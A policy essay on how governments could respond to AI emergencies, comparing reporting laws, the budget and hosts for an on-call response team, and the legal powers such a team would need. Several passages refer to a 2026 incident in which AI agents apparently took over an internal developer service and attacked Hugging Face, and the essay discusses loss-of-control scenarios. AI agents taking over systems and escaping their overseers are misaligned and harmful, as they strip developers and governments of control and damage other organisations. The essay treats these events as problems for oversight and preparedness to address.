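A National Security Area would not solve the problem, even if Congress extended it to AI, because guards who keep people out of a data centre cannot stop an AI agent inside from sending instructions over the network. It would be better for government lawyers to draft a court application in advance and for technical experts to know what evidence a judge would need. An on-call team could supply that evidence within hours if it had access to the logs.

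### What developers have to report

The states have gone further than the federal government on incident reporting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules inside and outside China. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report other "critical safety incidents". From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for repeat offences will reach up to $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

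The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity. Developers that follow it have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding EU law.

None of these deadlines would have saved much time in the Hugging Face case. The breach threatened nobody's life, so California's 24-hour limit probably didn't apply. If New York's rule had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report what it discovered on 20 July, but it went public on 21 July. A deadline that starts when the developer finds out also wouldn't have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to find out.

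A duty to report near-misses could have made a difference. If the deadline had been 24 hours, the government would have known by 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's internal services.

Nuclear power plants already report safety-system faults even when there is no sign of an accident. In 2024, a Connecticut utility notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civilian nuclear power, because a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown (Ortega, 2025, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). The reporting rule works because the NRC lists the faults that operators must report, so they don't have to guess how bad the consequences might have been.

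A report is also useful only if someone can act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new reporting laws assume whoever receives a report can work out who is responsible, contain the incident and repair the damage. California's Office of Emergency Services knows how to manage a wildfire, but it would have to find AI specialists elsewhere.

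### Proposals for a federal response

Proposals for AI emergencies that draw on nuclear precedents tend to use the power plant regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as their model rather than NEST. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended placing government auditors inside AI companies, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors at nuclear plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two of its staff at every plant.

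METR's investigators waited nine days for access after OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence. An auditor who already worked in the building would not have to wait, and might also have heard about the improvised message board in May, before anyone thought of it as an emergency. But two auditors could not investigate a major incident alone, so they would still need specialists they could call.

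Some concerns that Wasil and colleagues raised two years before the Hugging Face breach now look practical. They imagined employees who saw a threat developing at an AI company but did not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. They proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. They also wanted regular government interviews with developers' employees, emergency drills, and an AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. That unit seems closer to DOE's Watch Office than to a RAP team.

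Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on legal powers. Under this proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency through a contact point staffed at all hours.

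The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause with some access to the model's internals, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. These powers would go far beyond NEST's and would give the agency a clear reason to be on site.

The proposal has two serious gaps. A developer could have to report fewer incidents if it made fewer claims, which is why Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release. The rules would also cover only models that the public can use, so they would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing.

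Zhang and colleagues come closest to proposing an on-call roster in their paper on China. They suggest that a company in trouble might call on pre-vetted experts from government or independent organisations to advise it or help repair a vulnerable model. They mention this only briefly, and their paper is mainly about preventing emergencies. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and official guidelines set four levels of severity.

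RAND, a US research organisation, has studied the question through policy research and exercises. Somani and colleagues want developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to consider making incident reporting mandatory. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise whose participants asked for rapid AI and cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan written in advance. Of these, an on-call team would directly provide only the analysis, though it could help write the plan.

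Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do once prevention has failed. His framework separates containing an AI system and neutralising the threat from building up institutions and infrastructure that can survive it. This distinction is useful for staffing, because people who know how to isolate an agent may know little about keeping a hospital running while its computers are down.

### Which capabilities a government can improvise

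Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure what governments would need to prepare in advance. They collected scenarios involving loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each government capability, they asked whether it would be useful in a scenario, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could produce it in time without special preparation.

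The preparation gap measures how often a scenario required a capability that a government could not improvise. It was largest for loss of control, at 62%, followed by concentration of power at 57%, biological threats at 38% and cyberattacks at 36%. This ranking is plausible because health agencies and cyber responders already exist, while few officials have ever had to stop an AI agent.

The numbers deserve little weight. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves, covering only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rating none of those more than twice. They call the results illustrative.

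They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. An invented calculation shows why that would be a problem. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of having each capability ready, and the chances are independent. The chance of having all 12 is:

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

To have a 90% chance of a complete response, the government would need each capability to be ready about 99% of the time. Real emergencies are usually less demanding than this, since a partial response can still limit the harm. But the calculation is a good reason to test the whole chain, from the first call to the shutdown, rather than improve one part of it.

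In the pilot, coordination between institutions helped in many scenarios but seldom changed the outcome by itself. Cutting off a deployed AI system mattered in fewer scenarios but was more often decisive. A government could therefore start with coordination, which costs little and needs few new laws. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking which companies, agencies and foreign regulators that institution already works with.

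### CAISSI's role and budget

Egan and colleagues would give the lead to CAISSI, which was called CAISI when they wrote. It would coordinate the government's work on AI risks, while other departments kept their own specialists. CAISSI already tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2025 that it and its British counterpart had found weaknesses in their defences against users bypassing their models' safety rules.

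Its budget has been small. CAISSI received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025, while the UK's AI Security Institute was due to receive $88 million for 2026. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 100 staff | $34.2 million |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | $20 million |
| Computing | $5 million |
| Total | $59.2 million |

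Each employee would cost about $342,000: a $190,000 salary plus another 80% of that for benefits and overheads. The whole budget would be less than a quarter of the $268.0 million that NEST's budget line received in 2026.

The plan was for a testing centre, with no posts specifically for emergency response. It included 10 cyber experts, 20 general evaluators and AI scientists, and 10 information security specialists. Even if all 40 volunteered, they would fall short of the 50 people needed to staff one on-call team of eight, with each person on call one week in five. They would also have to stop testing models whenever an emergency began.

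The money for contracts could fill the gap more cheaply than new full-time posts. Suppose 50 outside experts each gave 20 days a year to training and duty, and CAISSI paid them at the daily cost of one of its own employees, assuming 220 working days a year:

50 × 20 × ($342,000 ÷ 220) ≈ $1.6 million

This is about 8% of the proposed contracts line. The best private specialists would probably charge more, and a long emergency would cost extra. Still, paying people to be available looks affordable, and getting them access to the companies is harder.

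### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration is now reviewing what the government should do. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton leads it with the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

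The force is a review body, not a response team. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began on the day of the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the force's charter directs it to review how the government learns about hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". The force is to leave industry primarily responsible for managing risks.

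A review that considered only existing powers might produce a well-organised team that could do little unless a developer invited it in. Existing law is enough to open a hotline, keep a roster and run exercises, but it is much less help if a developer refuses to admit investigators or restarts a dangerous test.

The force held its first meeting in mid-October. It adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report on the conservative news site RedState. Clayton said the members had agreed on a way to make sure companies carried out their September commitments.

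The force's members include the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. The director could help design posts for part-time experts and let agencies fill them quickly. The charter allows the force to continue beyond 120 days or hand its work to an agency, and that decision would be the natural time to choose a permanent host.

### Four possible hosts

An organization hosting an AI response team would need people who understand AI agents, access to AI companies, freedom from commercial pressure, and the ability to move quickly. Each of the obvious candidates lacks at least one of these.

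| Host | Expertise | Access to developers | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE laboratories | Strong on weapons information and secure computing; limited on runaway agents | By agreement only | Good, if they disclose research partnerships | Good; on-call systems already exist |
| CAISSI, with CISA and NSA | Model testing, cyber defence and intelligence | By agreement; developers can already report to all three | Good, though CAISSI relies on companies' goodwill | Could be good with one shared duty desk |
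| Independent evaluators | Strong on agents' behaviour | By invitation | Fairly good; some depend on free access to models | Slow without an agreement in advance |
| Developers' mutual-aid pool | The best knowledge of frontier systems | Immediate for each company's own systems | Weak | Very fast if the companies cooperate |

DOE's laboratories have the most experience of keeping scientists on call, and they are getting more involved in AI. In November 2025 Trump ordered DOE to build a national AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission, using the laboratories' supercomputers. The order also told DOE to write standard agreements for sharing data and models with companies and to set common security rules, according to Mondaq's *Genesis Catalyst*. These agreements and rules could make it easier to bring a suspect model to a laboratory. But working with companies may also make a laboratory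 reluctant to criticise one whose technology it uses.

CAISI, CISA and the NSA could cover more of the work together than any one of them could alone. CISA deals with victims of cyberattacks, the NSA can look for a foreign government behind an incident, and CAISI knows how to test models. But each agency may assume that another is handling the call, so a single duty officer would need authority to commit people from all three.

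Independent evaluators did the most informative outside work on the Hugging Face breach, but an organisation such as METR would be a poor choice to run the whole response. It can't protect classified information on the government's behalf or require a company to do anything, and it has to stay on good terms with developers to keep doing its ordinary research.

In a mutual-aid pool, AI companies would help each other respond to a crisis, much as electricity companies lend each other repair crews after a storm. They could build it on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to share information about risks. The pool could be very good at searching for stolen keys and spotting an attack that had reached several companies, but it would be a bad judge of whether one of its own members could safely restart.

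On balance, CAISI looks like the best lead, with CISA running the duty desk. The DOE laboratories could manage the roster and provide secure computers, since they already know how to do both. Independent evaluators could fill many of the places on the roster, and developers would search their own records and carry out shutdowns. NIST and DOE reached an agreement in August 2026, and they could use another to divide the emergency work.

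This arrangement has more parts than NEST, so it would need one person in charge who, like the NEST Director, could activate people without asking each employer. Otherwise, agencies could spend the first hours of an emergency in meetings with each other.

The host would need foreign contacts too, as the Medicare case in Australia showed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union joined a convention on helping each other in nuclear emergencies. Egan and colleagues see the convention as a precedent for working with rivals on AI and suggest starting with talks between Chinese and American officials, academics and companies about how to respond to incidents.

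### The powers it would need

NEST keeps scientific advice separate from legal authority, and an AI team should probably do the same. CAISI learns about unreleased models because companies choose to work with it, and they might share less if its testers could order them to stop. CAISI's experts could instead make a recommendation, and CISA or the Justice Department could use whatever compulsory powers Congress provided.

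Four powers would cover most of what went wrong in 2026:

- Preserve evidence. An official could require a developer to keep particular logs, model copies and server images as soon as an incident came to light.
- Search for a match. Every frontier developer would have to check its records for a stolen key or an internet address within a day and describe where it had looked.
- Enter and examine. A small team could see the relevant records on the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules both sides had already accepted.
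- Pause or delay a restart. A judge could approve a short order covering the affected agents, and the government would have to justify any extension.

Searches and preservation orders could be routine, because a search costs a company little and a preservation order doesn't change how the company operates. Pausing a system could cost millions of dollars, so it should require stronger evidence and a judge's approval.

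Even with these powers, an AI team could not match what aviation regulators can do. Ortega recalls that US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center. Officials could reach pilots through air traffic control, which was already giving them instructions. The government has no equivalent channel to every data centre, and an order to a company takes effect only as fast as its staff can carry it out.

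### Objections

The AI roster should join the existing cyber response system, much as NEST joins an FBI investigation. A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in pursuing cyber attackers and the Department of Homeland Security, which now includes CISA, the lead in helping victims. A separate AI agency with its own hotline and investigators could duplicate their work and cause confusion.

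But in July 2026 nobody in the existing system could tell Hugging Face whose agent had attacked it. Cyber responders needed someone to ask the AI developers to search their records and someone to interpret what the agents were doing. If the attacker had turned out to be an ordinary criminal with a script, the AI experts could have stood down.

Companies may also become less open once reporting leads to investigations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that the government set up after a 2021 order, is an example. In 2024, the board published a blunt report on Microsoft's security failures after Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts. When it later investigated Chinese intrusions into telephone networks, companies were reluctant to share information, and the board had no power to demand it. The administration dismissed the board's members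 in early 2025.

Egan and colleagues sensibly conclude that a new AI review board should be able to issue subpoenas but should also protect companies from some liability when they cooperate. Similarly, under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that promptly reports a near miss should face milder consequences than one that hides it. The protection should not cover harm caused by recklessness, or companies could act recklessly and then limit their liability by confessing.

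The government could also abuse these powers. An emergency team might let officials see trade secrets, or a president might use a supposed incident to punish a company he disliked. The danger is greater if an intelligence chief supervises the work, because much of it could remain secret. Clayton himself argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and his force's charter warns against overregulation.

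Liability laws can compensate victims and may make developers more careful, but they don't provide a way to find an AI agent that is still breaking into computers. The risk of abuse is a good reason to limit the powers to specific incidents and a few days at a time, and to require a judge's approval for any shutdown and a public report afterwards.

Even without a law, companies might have little protection in a severe crisis. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials could quickly override legal obstacles if they believed civilisation was at stake. The government would then decide its powers over a developer at the time, with no agreed limits and perhaps no technical advice on which machines to turn off.
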